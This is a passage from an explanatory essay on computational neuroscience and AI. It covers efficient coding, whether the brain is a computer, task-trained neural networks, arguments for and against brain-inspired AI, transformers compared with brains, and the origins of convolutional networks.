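With even spacing, the four rates occur 8, 16, 6 and 2 times. With efficient spacing, each occurs 8 times. Shannon's formula for the information in a response is

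H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of glimpses that produce rate i. The result is in bits, and one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Even spacing gives 1.70 bits per glimpse and efficient spacing gives 2, the most that four rates can carry. The efficient neuron separates levels 3 and 4, which are common, and lumps together levels 5 to 8, which are rare.

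If the neuron has many rates instead of four, the best response to a brightness x is r(x) = r_max × F(x), where r_max is the highest rate and F(x) is the share of inputs darker than x. The curve is steepest where inputs are most common. In 1981 the biologist Simon Laughlin measured the contrasts in natural scenes, calculated this curve and found that it closely matched the responses of cells in a blowfly's eye. Since he had measured the scenes separately from the cells, he could not adjust the curve to fit their responses. This is a model in the strict sense, and natural selection can explain the match without assuming a designer or a reader of the neuron's message.

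But which neuron counts as efficient depends on what is scarce. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, define efficient coding as representing variables with as little energy as possible, and spikes use energy. In the example, the efficient neuron averages 15 spikes per second and the evenly spaced one about 10.6, so the evenly spaced neuron conveys more information per spike. A researcher who chose between the two measures after seeing the recordings could call either neuron optimal. This is a general problem with explaining circuits by what they maximize. *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network* (2021) notes that it is still hard to test which of the proposed functions, if any, a real circuit performs.

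### Convergence

Gershman recommends looking for convergence between engineering and neuroscience. Suppose engineers invent an algorithm to solve a problem, and neuroscientists then find evidence for it in the brain. The engineers then have a clue that they are on the right track, at least if they want human-like intelligence. The neuroscientists know that their proposed mechanism can solve the problem, which they don't know about many theories of the brain. Gershman calls convergence neither necessary nor sufficient for a good algorithm.

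When neuroscientists report finding an algorithm in the brain, the strength of the evidence depends on how they looked for it. Suppose the algorithm has a 20 per cent chance of being in the brain before any experiment, and an experiment would detect it 80 per cent of the time if it were there. If the experiment gives a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when the algorithm is absent, a positive result raises the chance to 67 per cent. If the researchers tend to see the algorithm in ambiguous data, and the false alarm rate is 40 per cent, a positive result raises the chance to only 33 per cent.

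Gershman's own argument about the innocent eye makes the second case a serious worry. If researchers see what their theories prepare them to see, then they find the engineers' algorithm partly because they looked for it. The remedy is to test that algorithm against a rival that makes different predictions.

His example of convergence concerns noise. Neurons respond differently to the same stimulus on different occasions, and engineers have found several uses for such randomness. Some programs estimate probabilities by drawing many random samples, so a neuron's fluctuations might be samples from a range of possible interpretations. If so, responses should vary more when a stimulus is ambiguous. Other programs occasionally try a random action in case it works better than the usual one. If neural noise serves that purpose, responses should vary more when an animal doesn't yet know which action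 works best. These ideas from engineering are still mainly speculations about what the noise is for, and experiments are needed to decide between them.

### Two meanings of "computer"

In 2022, Blake Richards of McGill University and Timothy Lillicrap of DeepMind tried to end the argument over whether the brain is a computer by tracing it to two uses of the word "computer".

Computer scientists call a function computable if some algorithm yields its values. Turing and the logician Alonzo Church each defined this idea precisely in 1936, and their definitions turned out to be equivalent. Richards and Lillicrap observed that, in practice, computer scientists reserve the word "computer" for physical machinery that could in theory compute *any* computable function. If the word covered anything that carries out a computable function, it would include a thrown ball, because the ball follows a parabola.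 Computer scientists do apply the word to devices made of DNA or quantum bits, which work nothing like a laptop.

Richards and Lillicrap gave two main reasons for counting the brain as a computer. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any program, given enough time. Artificial neural networks can also compute any computable function, and real neural circuits are presumably at least as capable.

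Scholars outside computer science usually use "computer" to mean a machine that carries out instructions one after another, stores symbols and passively turns inputs into outputs. Brains do many things at once, spread their activity over many cells and control a body whose movements change the next input. Richards and Lillicrap agreed that the brain is not a computer in this sense. They concluded that both sides were right by their own definitions and should drop the dispute. Those who adopt the computer-science definition could then ask what kind of computer the brain is.

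Brette replied within months in *Brains as Computers*, objecting that the words "can in theory" hide the need for someone to program the machine, which is the point of his example of a heap of transistors. He added that computer scientists themselves build their theory around programs. For example, they measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

Both reasons establish less than they seem to. The first shows that people who have learned to follow written instructions can follow any set of them. A cat can't, although its brain is also made of neurons. The second takes what is true of a whole family of networks and applies it to a single network. A McCulloch–Pitts net computes one logical function until someone changes its weights. Mathematicians have described single networks with fixed weights that can run any program if their activities can take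 values of unlimited precision, but nobody has shown that a cat's brain is such a network.

Even if Richards and Lillicrap are right about the word "computer", their argument mostly doesn't address Brette's. Brette asks whether a brain locates a sound through a sequence of elementary steps, and a brain could be a computer in the first sense whether or not it does. Similarly, someone who can do long division on paper doesn't necessarily catch a ball by doing long division. The first sense even covers analog computers, which work with continuously varying quantities, much like the voltage across Brette's membrane. Richards and Lillicrap do refute the cruder objection that computational theories of the brain should be rejected because a brain looks nothing like a laptop.

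### Networks trained on tasks

Richards, Lillicrap and a large group of colleagues had already proposed in 2019 that neuroscientists use deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, as a framework for their theories. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* (2023) lists three things that a researcher specifies in this approach: the objective function (the goal), the learning rule and the architecture. Training then sets the strengths of the network's connections.

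To study vision, for instance, a researcher might choose a network with several layers and local connections, set it the goal of naming objects in photographs, and train it with backpropagation. The researcher then compares the network's units with neurons in a monkey shown the same photographs, and changes the architecture, goal or training method if the match is poor. Nobody decides that a particular unit should respond to edges. Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020), in *If deep learning is the answer, then what is the question?*, see this as the main advance on the networks of the 1980s, whose inputs and outputs researchers had to label by hand.

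Such training looks less like ordinary engineering than Brette's contrast between machines and organisms would suggest. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, describe evolution as a blind fitting process and ask whether the brain learns by similar brute force. Engineers who train a network don't plan its inner workings either. But they choose its goal, whereas any goal a neuroscientist assigns to a brain region is a hypothesis. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, proposed that the brain has many goals, optimizing different quantities in different places and at different ages.

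Saxe and colleagues like the framework but complain that it offers "only the scantiest roadmap". Nobody has general principles for choosing a design, and the resulting network can be as hard to understand as the brain. They recommend studying networks simple enough to analyse mathematically.

One of their examples concerns how children learn categories. Children tell animals from plants before they tell roses from daisies, and they acquire such distinctions in fairly sudden stages. Consider a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear function. Let u be how much of a distinction it has learned, and s how strongly the examples support that distinction. If the two layers start with equal small weights, learning follows

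du/dt = 2u(s − u)

With only one layer of weights, it follows du/dt = s − u.

If s is 4 for animals and plants and 1 for roses and daisies, and u starts at 0.01, the two-layer network has half learned the broad distinction at time 0.75 and the fine one only at time 2.3. The one-layer network half learns both at about 0.69. Both networks end up with the same knowledge, but only the two-layer network acquires it in stages. Each of its layers changes in proportion to the weights in the other, so learning starts slowly and then speeds up, soonest for the distinction with the most support. Saxe and colleagues acknowledge that real neurons are not linear. Still, the equations explain why depth produces stages, which a close match between a large network and a set of recordings would not.

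Simple networks can also help to tell learning rules apart. Suppose a monkey is learning to distinguish a line tilted at 44 degrees from one at 46, and each of its neurons has a bell-shaped tuning curve with a peak of 100 spikes per second and a standard deviation of 15 degrees. A neuron that prefers 45 degrees fires at almost 100 for both lines, so it is very active but useless for the task. One that prefers 30 degrees fires at about 65 for the first line and 57 for the second. A simple Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between cells that are active together, changes the most active neurons most. Gradient descent, which adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error, changes the most informative ones most. According to Saxe and colleagues, the second pattern fits the results of experiments on trained animals. This is evidence against the simple Hebbian rule, but it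 does not identify the brain's algorithm, because other rules might produce the same pattern.

### Which details matter

All these networks leave out most of what biologists know about neurons. Whittington and Dorrell ask which omissions matter, and distinguish details that constrain the brain's algorithms from details that only support them. For example, a computer's limited memory restricts which algorithms it can run, while the treatment of its silicon is vital but imposes no such restriction.

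They argue that surprisingly few biological details constrain the algorithm once one knows the task and assumes a neural network. Two of their favourite examples are that firing rates cannot be negative and that activity uses energy. Suppose two neurons must represent two quantities, x and y, which vary independently between −1 and 1. One neuron could carry x and the other y, or the pair could carry the mixtures (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. Both schemes convey the same information. To avoid negative rates, each neuron needs a baseline that offsets its lowest value. The baseline is 1 for the separate neurons and 1.41 for the mixed ones, so the average total activity is 2 for the separate pair and 2.83 for the mixed pair. Saving energy therefore favours having each neuron represent a single quantity.

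The advantage disappears if x and y are never extreme together. If their sizes add up to at most 1, the mixtures stay between −0.71 and 0.71, and the mixed pair needs a total of only 1.41. So the theory predicts specialized neurons in some environments and mixed ones in others. Whittington and Dorrell use this reasoning to explain when grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves, shift their pattern towards rewards.

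Whittington and Dorrell guess that spiking, dendrites, ion channels and oscillations, among other details, play a lesser role in the choice of algorithm. Hopfield would presumably hesitate to include oscillations, since he suggested that evolution may have put synchronized firing to use. Whittington and Dorrell allow for exceptions, including neurons that compute with the timing of spikes, and describe their thesis as "a long way from substantiated". To confirm it, researchers would have to know what a circuit computes and by which algorithm, and in vision they often don't even know the task.

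### Could the framework be wrong?

Critics of the framework suspect that it can accommodate any result. A polynomial with ten coefficients can pass through any ten points on a graph, so a perfect fit isn't evidence that a polynomial law produced them. Many artificial neural networks can likewise approximate practically any function, and a researcher whose network doesn't match the brain can change the architecture, the goal or the training data and try again. *Beyond the reducing valve* (2026) cites a large comparison in which very different architectures and goals predicted the brain's visual responses almost equally well. If so, researchers can't use good predictions to determine which design resembles the brain.

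Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, accept that no single experiment could refute the framework as a whole. They follow the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that a research programme has a core that its members take for granted and a belt of hypotheses that they test. Here the core is the belief that artificial neural networks are the best way to understand the brain's computations. The claim that a particular network resembles the visual system is a hypothesis in the belt. If that claim fails, researchers should use the failure to find a better network. They should abandon the core only if such repairs stop leading to new predictions that come true.

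Astronomers did much the same with Newton's laws. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, they kept the laws and proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to its calculated position. They also proposed an unseen planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. This looked just as reasonable beforehand, but the planet did not exist, and Einstein eventually replaced Newton's theory.

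Trained networks have had some successes of the first kind. Doerig and colleagues describe how Pinglei Bao and co-workers reduced the activity in the late layers of an object-classifying network to a few dimensions. They found that neurons in the macaque's inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognizing objects, responded along the same dimensions, including neurons in a "no-man's land" whose preferences nobody had been able to describe. Other researchers have used networks to design images that make chosen neurons fire faster than any natural image the researchers had tried.

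These results show that the framework does more than fit old data. They don't show that the brain produces its responses the way the network does, since a different network might have led researchers to the same dimensions or the same images. Doerig and colleagues also concede to the critics that neuroscientists can no longer simply borrow the engineers' best networks. Around 2014, the networks that did best on the engineers' own tests were also the best at predicting brain activity. With newer networks, better performance on those tests no longer brings better predictions of neural firing, so Doerig and colleagues conclude that neuroscientists need to develop their own models and measures.

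## Whether AI should learn from the brain: the case for and the case against

If an artificial neural network can get better at engineers' tests without getting better at predicting brain activity, perhaps engineers don't need to study brains. Some AI researchers think they don't. Others reply that the brain is the only general intelligence anyone has been able to examine, and that engineers would be foolish to ignore it.

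### The only working example

In his 2012 essay, Hassabis expected neuroscience to help AI in two ways. Structures in the brain, such as grid cells or the layers of the visual system, might inspire new algorithms. Neuroscientists might also find that the brain uses an algorithm engineers already have. Gershman later recommended looking for this kind of convergence. Hassabis also hoped that research on how people form concepts from what they perceive would let engineers connect the symbols in a language program to the real world.

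Five years later he and three co-authors gave the reasoning behind this in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017). They assume that there are a vast number of possible designs for an intelligent system and that very few would work. The human brain is the only existing proof that human-level general intelligence is possible, so engineers can narrow their search by studying how it works.

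Suppose a design involves 20 yes-or-no choices, giving 1,048,576 possible designs. If evidence from the brain settles ten of them, only 1,024 designs remain. But some features of the brain exist because of how cells grow, and may not suit a computer. If each choice copied from the brain independently has a 10 per cent chance of excluding every design that would work on a computer, the chance that none of the ten does so is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

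Hassabis and his co-authors reduce this risk by treating biological plausibility as "a guide, not a strict requirement". They want to borrow from the brain at the top two of Marr's levels, the problem and the algorithm, and mostly ignore the physical details. The Blue Brain Project, by contrast, tried to reproduce neural circuits closely. Hassabis and his co-authors also advise engineers to put more money and work into an algorithm that performs disappointingly if it turns out to be central to the brain.

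The advice to learn from the brain is only as good as the neuroscience behind it, and neuroscientists seldom know for certain which algorithm a circuit uses. The advice also depends heavily on the assumption that working designs for intelligence are rare. The brain proves that at least one exists, but if there are many others, engineers with enough computing power may find one of those first.

### The NeuroAI programme

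In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022) called for a large investment in NeuroAI, research that joins neuroscience and AI. The 27 researchers included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning. The group was less interested in abstract reasoning than in abilities that people share with other animals. They observed that a computer could beat anyone at chess, but no machine could walk to the shelf, take down the chess set and put out the pieces.

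"Catalyzing next-generation artificial intelligence through NeuroAI" proposed an "embodied Turing test". In Turing's original test, a judge tries to tell a machine's conversation from a person's. In the new one, a judge would compare an artificial animal with its living counterpart, so an artificial beaver would have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees. Researchers would begin with worms and flies and work up through fish and rodents to primates, doing much of the work in simulation.

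Zador and colleagues expected engineers to learn from brains how to control a body. In animals, low-level circuits can keep a movement going without commands from higher ones, and movements that at first need slow planning gradually become fast reflexes. They also hoped that studying brains would help make AI more flexible. A program that had mastered a video game could fail badly if someone changed a few pixels, and a self-driving car trained to avoid falling crates might brake just as hard for an empty plastic bag.

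Some of their judgements soon looked dated, including the claim that language models lacked common sense because the models learned words only from their statistical relations to other words. In an interview with Middlebrooks (2024), *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, recalled insisting to people at DeepMind and Google that a language model would never be any good without grounding, meaning some experience of the things words refer to. An early version of ChatGPT stumbled when he asked what was wrong with making shoelaces out of uncooked spaghetti. GPT-4 explained the problem at length, and Zador conceded, "Yes, I was wrong." Engineers had built useful language programs without waiting for neuroscientists to explain how people form concepts.

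### Energy and data

The hope that learning from the brain could save energy has held up better. The human brain runs on about 20 watts. According to Zador and colleagues, training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours, enough to run a brain for about 5,700 years.

In his essay for The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks*, Zador gives two likely reasons why brains use less energy than computers. Neurons spend most of their energy on spikes, and those in the cortex fire only about once every ten seconds. Brains also tolerate a lot of noise. Up to 90 per cent of spikes may fail to release any transmitter at a synapse. In a computer, a single wrong bit can ruin a calculation, so computers use a great deal of energy to keep their zeros and ones distinct.

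Comparisons in watts can mislead, however. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (2025) objects that they leave out how much work each system does. Suppose a 700-watt chip, serving many users at once, writes 1,000 words a second, while a person speaks 2.5. The chip then uses 0.7 joules per word and the 20-watt brain uses 8. But Zador points out that a conversation occupies only a small part of the brain. If that part is a tenth, the brain's figure falls to 0.8 joules, close to the chip's. Any estimate of how much more efficient the brain is therefore depends on what is counted.

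Even a real advantage may not carry over to existing hardware. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report on an August 2025 workshop, points out that the graphics processors used for AI are excellent at multiplying large tables of numbers but inefficient when most of the entries are zero. A network that is mostly silent, like the cortex, therefore wastes much of such a chip's capacity. Neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons, suit these networks better, but in 2022 Zador and colleagues conceded that nobody had found a "killer application" for them.

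Zador also expects AI to learn from fewer examples. Models such as GPT-4 were trained on dozens of terabytes of text. At six bytes per word, 30 terabytes is 5 trillion words. A child who hears 20,000 words a day for three years hears about 22 million, less than 1/200,000 of that. Zador thinks animals can learn from less because they inherit much of what they need. A genome is far too small to list every connection in a large brain, so evolution had to compress its solutions into rules for growing circuits. Zador calls this constraint a "genomic bottleneck". He suggests that engineers compress the design of a network in a similar way, so that it starts out with useful structure and needs less training.

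The comparison with a child leaves out evolution, as Zador's own explanation implies. Hundreds of millions of years of trial and error went into the child's starting point, while a language model usually starts from random weights. Training the model on trillions of words may be closer to evolution and childhood combined than to childhood alone. A compressed starting point is still worth trying, but the enormous ratio of the model's training data to the child's doesn't show how much data that starting point would save.

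### Learning for life

Fellous and colleagues add some hopes for learning from the brain that became clearer once language models were widely used. A language model learns during a long and expensive training run, and its weights then stay fixed while people use it. Continuing to update the weights tends to damage what the model learned before. People, by contrast, keep learning all their lives, and consolidate new memories during sleep without losing many old ones.

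The workshop participants propose a system in which some connections change quickly and others slowly, as in the brain, so that it could adapt at once without overwriting long-established knowledge. Signals modelled on neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that alter how whole groups of neurons behave, would control when and what the system learned. For robustness, the participants suggest a module that predicts and corrects disturbances, as the cerebellum does, and a fast memory for single events, based on the hippocampus. They hope an AI supercomputer will eventually run on less than a kilowatt, but expect this to take at least 20 years.

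The report lists its own field's weaknesses, including that there are "not enough 'success stories'" and that most AI researchers don't care about neuroscience. One participant, Brad Aimone of Sandia National Laboratories, complains that people have long been able to find some justification for toy ideas about cognition in the brain's complexity. He expects wiring maps and better recordings to end this by showing which ideas are false.

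### The brain as its own teacher

Adam Marblestone, who once worked in DeepMind's neuroscience team, makes a narrower case in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*. He divides AI into architectures, learning rules and training signals, the last of which determine what a system learns to do. He thinks engineers have largely mastered the first two but have barely explored training signals, where they may still be able to learn from the brain.

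He builds on the work of Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, who divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts out knowing little and learns patterns from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate and supplies rewards and other teaching signals. Because an animal can't learn from its own death, the steering subsystem has to reward useful intermediate steps, such as play and exploration.

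People feel ashamed when they blunder in front of a scientist they admire, but evolution cannot have wired in the concept of a scientist. To explain how learned concepts can trigger such reactions, Byrnes suggests that circuits he calls Thought Assessors learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. For example, babies laugh when something is slightly alarming but basically safe, such as tickling. Suppose that an assessor receives input from one cell that responds to a playmate's grin and another that responds to rain, both with a weight of 0.5. In the simplest version of this learning, each event moves the active input's weight halfway towards the right prediction, which is 1 if laughter follows and 0 if it doesn't. After two grins followed by laughter, the first weight is 0.875. After two showers without laughter, the second is 0.125. The grin can now take the place of the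 tickle, and further learning of this kind might lead a person to laugh at a joke.

Marblestone cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate number of its cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put most of its detailed instructions there. This fits Byrnes's theory but doesn't test the assessors, and Marblestone admits that confirming the details would take enormous brain-mapping projects. He hopes engineers can learn how the brain produces friendly motives and design AI rewards that do the same. But he says the theory may have little to offer AI safety if large language models can reach general intelligence without continual learning.

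### Mathematics without the brain

In his 2014 interview with Gomes, Michael Jordan called it "patently false" that deep learning draws on an understanding of how the brain learns or makes decisions. He didn't think anyone had such an understanding. Neuroscientists had made progress with single cells, but he expected them to need decades or even centuries to discover the principles behind perception and memory. He considered backpropagation, the most successful learning method, a move away from neural realism.

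Jordan was especially doubtful about chips that imitate neurons. Their designers copied the brain's structure without knowing what algorithm would run on it and trusted that a use would turn up, which he called faith. But he didn't oppose all inspiration from the brain. In the early 1980s, when computer scientists thought mainly of machines that do one thing after another, the image of a highly parallel brain had helped them think differently. His objection was to using the brain to make claims about what AI had achieved.

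A few months later, Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Facebook, made a similar complaint in another *IEEE Spectrum* interview. He disliked hearing that deep learning works just like the brain, because the comparison made the technology seem magical and encouraged hype. LeCun signed the NeuroAI manifesto seven years later. This is consistent with his earlier view, since an engineer can look for ideas in the brain and still refuse to advertise the result as brain-like.

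Jordan's record as a forecaster is mixed. He expected question-answering programs to improve one narrow subject at a time, and said that with a billion dollars he might start with something like geography. Language models have since learned to answer questions on almost any subject. He underestimated how fast AI would become general, but engineers built these models without the theory of the brain that he had said was missing.

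Amnon Shashua, co-founder of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, had given a reason to expect this in an essay printed alongside those of Brooks and Hassabis. Signals travel through the brain five or six orders of magnitude more slowly than through a modern processor, and a computer's memory is practically unlimited. A brain must therefore learn from few examples and do many things at once, while a computer can use brute force. Mobileye's system, for example, learned to recognize pedestrians from millions of pictures. Shashua thought that knowing the brain's algorithms would help AI enormously, but he warned that the best algorithm for a computer might be a different one. Von Neumann's comparison of two ways to multiply had supported the same conclusion.

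### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for relying on computing power is Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of how machines learn from reward), describes a pattern that recurs over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off. Eventually a more general method overtakes the program by using far more computation.

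The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In vision, engineers replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other shapes with networks that learn their own features.

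Suppose that built-in knowledge makes a program perform as well as one without it that has ten times the computing power. If available power doubles every two years, the program without built-in knowledge reaches that level in 6.6 years. By then the program with built-in knowledge could also have ten times as much power, and it would keep its lead if it could use the extra power well. Sutton argues that it usually can't, because hand-built knowledge complicates a program in ways that make extra computation less useful. He allows that, in principle, building in knowledge and relying on more computation "need not run counter to each other".

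Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" never mentions the brain, though people often cite it against brain-inspired AI. It criticizes building in "how we think we think", which comes from introspection and expertise, not from neuroscience. Sutton wants researchers to build in only general methods for discovering things, and a learning rule taken from the brain could be one of those. He also notes that modern vision networks keep convolution, which has biological roots. His argument counts strongly against copying a brain's finished contents, such as a particular set of feature detectors, but much less against Marblestone's proposal to learn how the brain trains itself. Still, anyone who wrote out hundreds of human instincts by hand as rewards would be doing what Sutton warns against.

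### Aircraft and birds

Genetic Literacy Project's *The human brain may not be such a great model* (2020) uses the familiar comparison with aeroplanes, which fly although they look little like birds. Perhaps AI needn't imitate the brain either.

The reply is that birds and aeroplanes have more in common than their looks suggest. The lift on a wing is

L = ½ρv²SC

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the area of the wing and C a number that depends on its shape and angle. Take air at 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre. A gull with 0.2 square metres of wing, gliding at 10 metres per second with C at 0.82, gets just enough lift to carry one kilogram. An airliner with 120 square metres of wing, taking off at 70 metres per second with C at 1.9, can lift about 68 tonnes. The formula applies to both, and engineers who know it can leave out the feathers. Early designers also learned from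 birds directly. Wilbur Wright watched them twist their wingtips to keep their balance, and the Wright brothers built wings that twisted. Later designers replaced these with hinged flaps.

This is close to what Hassabis and colleagues recommend, which is to borrow the brain's principles rather than copy its cells. But the comparison with flight helps their case less than it may seem to, because nobody has an equation for intelligence that covers both brains and computers. The same article says that researchers in both fields want a universal theory of intelligence but have "a muddle of details" instead. Without that theory, an engineer can't tell which features of the brain are essential to intelligence and which are incidental.

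### Why transformers are the main exhibit

Until about 2017, the brain seemed to be a good guide for building systems that process language. Brains are full of loops, and engineers used recurrent networks, which also have loops. Such a network reads one word at a time and combines it with a state left over from the words before. Engineers then developed the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Dean Buonomano, a neuroscientist who studies how neural circuits keep time, uses the transformer as the main example in his 2025 essay for The Transmitter, *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*.

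A transformer turns each word into a list of numbers and uses it to compute three shorter lists, called a query, a key and a value. In a step engineers call attention, it multiplies a word's query by the key of each word in view and uses the results to set how much of each value goes into the word's new list. For example, in "the cat slept", the query for "slept" might be (1, 2) and the keys for the three words (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Multiplying matching entries and adding them up gives scores of 0, 2 and 1. The network raises e to the power of each score (real transformers scale the scores down first) and divides each result by the total, which gives shares of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The new list for "slept" therefore consists mostly of information about the cat.

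Buonomano points out several ways a transformer differs from a brain. An ordinary artificial neuron multiplies an activity by a stored weight, which can stand for the strength of a synapse. Attention multiplies one activity by another, which he calls awkward to carry out with neurons. It also has little to do with what psychologists mean by attention, such as deciding to listen to one voice in a crowded room. A transformer has no sense of time. It tags each word with its position, since otherwise "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would be the same collection of words. He writes that, without help from another program, ChatGPT could not wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada.

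A transformer also lacks a working memory of the usual kind. After producing a word, it adds that word to the text and takes the longer text as its next input. In practice, engineers save the keys and values of earlier words to avoid computing them again. These records are a kind of memory, but they accumulate rather than keep changing as brain activity does.

Leaving out the loops had great advantages for training. In a recurrent network, the error signal has to travel back through the text one word at a time. If each step multiplies the signal by 0.9, only about 0.00003 of it is left after 100 steps, and if each multiplies it by 1.1, it grows nearly 14,000-fold. A transformer avoids this by connecting distant words directly. A recurrent network also has to read a text of 1,000 words in 1,000 successive steps, whereas a transformer in training can compare all of its roughly 500,000 pairs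 of words at once. This takes more arithmetic, but of the kind that graphics processors do best.

Even supporters of NeuroAI accept much of this. Zador told Middlebrooks that transformers are "almost a counterexample" to the field's successes, and that they succeeded because they fit the hardware so well. Marblestone agrees that their design drew little from the brain.

Some researchers see a resemblance between transformers and the brain. Fellous and colleagues compare attention to the way circuits in the visual cortex adjust their response to a stimulus according to its surroundings. Another essay in The Transmitter compares the way a transformer feeds its output back into its input with a loop between the cortex and the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help produce sequences of movements. Both comparisons are still metaphors, too loose to test by experiment. Even if they were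 accurate, they wouldn't show that engineers needed the brain, since engineering and evolution may have reached similar solutions independently.

Buonomano also questions the hope that wiring maps will reveal the brain's principles. ChatGPT's engineers know all of its connections and weights, but this has not given them a quick or deep understanding of how it works. A complete map of a mouse's brain, which some of the NeuroAI workshop's participants hope to turn into hardware within five years, might be just as hard to learn from. He still expects AI to continue borrowing from neuroscience occasionally, but thinks the two fields will keep drifting apart as long as AI runs on digital computers.

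### AI at the end of 2026

Zador already granted in his essay that AI could prove theorems and write complex programs. By December 2026, AI systems had settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and they often completed programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. This is strong evidence that abstract reasoning doesn't require closely imitating the brain. It is weaker evidence about the abilities that the NeuroAI manifesto put first. Zador's examples of what AI could not do were stalking an antelope and spinning a web, and Fellous and colleagues still count adaptable robots and lifelong learning among the open problems.

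It is harder to tell which ingredients are responsible. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's architecture and size, and the leading companies still don't publish the full designs of their best systems. Outsiders therefore can't tell how closely these systems follow the ordinary transformer design, or whether they include a memory or training method partly inspired by neuroscience. Researchers can inspect publicly downloadable models, but those are some months behind the best systems.

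The two camps also want different things from AI. Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist who contributed a statement to the report by Fellous and colleagues, thinks the term "artificial general intelligence" now covers two separate goals. One is a system that can do most economically valuable work, and he expects language models with software tools to achieve much of this. The other is a system that learns continually from its own experience, as people do, which he thinks will need a different design. The history of AI supports Jordan and Sutton on the first goal. For the second, animals are still the only working examples, but engineers have not yet shown that copying them is the quickest way to build such a system.

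## What AI has in fact taken from neuroscience

Supporters of NeuroAI base their case for its future largely on what neuroscience has already contributed to AI. Zador and colleagues call neuroscience "an essential driver of progress" in AI and trace the networks behind the recent boom to Hubel and Wiesel's recordings from the visual cortex. At a 2024 workshop of the National Academies, speakers including the neural network pioneers James McClelland and Terrence Sejnowski gave a similar history, from the perceptron, a 1950s machine that learned to sort patterns by adjusting its weights, to convolutional networks. Gershman examined two of the usual examples and concluded that AI owes something to the brain, but much less than people say.

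"Inspired by the brain" can mean very different things. Engineers may copy something neuroscientists have discovered, work out a method themselves with a rough picture of the brain in mind, or find a method first and notice the resemblance later. Dates and citations help to tell these cases apart. It also matters whether the borrowed part is what makes the machine work.

### Convolutional networks

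A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image. Its history begins with two kinds of cell that Hubel and Wiesel described in 1959 and 1962. A simple cell responds to a bar or edge at one angle and in one place, while a complex cell responds to an edge at its preferred angle anywhere within a larger patch. They suggested that each complex cell collects signals from several simple cells that prefer the same angle at neighbouring places.

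Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK's research laboratories, built this suggestion into a network called the neocognitron in 1980. One layer contained sheets of units, and all the units in a sheet detected the same feature, each in a different place. A unit in the next layer responded if any of a small group of these units did, so it kept responding when the feature moved slightly. Fukushima stacked several such pairs of layers, and the later ones responded to larger and more complicated shapes. The network learned by strengthening the most active unit's connections and copying the change to the rest of its sheet, not by backpropagation.

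In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train a network with a similar layout on handwritten digits from US zip codes. It misread 5 per cent of the 2,007 digits held back for testing.

The design of LeCun's network greatly reduced the number of values that training had to set in the first layer. The image had 16 × 16 = 256 pixels, and the layer had 12 sheets of 8 × 8 units, or 768 units. If each unit had a bias and a weight for every pixel, training would have to set 768 × 257 = 197,376 numbers. Each unit received input only from a patch of 5 × 5 pixels, which reduces the total to 768 × 26 = 19,968. The units in each sheet also shared the same 25 weights, though each had its own bias, which reduces the total further to 12 × 25 + 768 = 1,068.

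This last step, called weight sharing, mattered because LeCun and colleagues had only 7,291 training examples, and a network with hundreds of thousands of adjustable numbers could have fitted those examples without learning to read new digits. Weight sharing also lets a network that has learned to detect a stroke in one corner detect it in the others.

Gershman objects that weight sharing contradicts the recordings that inspired the design. With weight sharing, the cells in a layer are shifted copies of one another, but the cells Hubel and Wiesel recorded were not. Some had a long, narrow central region with broad flanks, others had a large centre with slit-shaped flanks, and a cell's two flanks often differed. The cells responded to regions of the visual field ranging from 4 to 10 degrees across. Among the cells for which Hubel and Wiesel reported responses to each eye, 36 responded to only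 one eye and 9 to either. In a 1974 study that Fukushima did not cite, they added that these regions grow larger away from the centre of gaze.

So the engineers' departure from the biology was very useful, but Gershman's argument counts against only part of what AI took from neuroscience. Restricting each unit to a small patch of the image cut the number of parameters in LeCun's first layer about tenfold, and real visual cells do respond to small patches. Sharing the weights cut the number nearly nineteenfold again, but that step has no counterpart in the recordings. The alternation between detecting a feature and tolerating a change in its position also came from Hubel and Wiesel, although it was their hypothesis about the wiring and not something they had observed.

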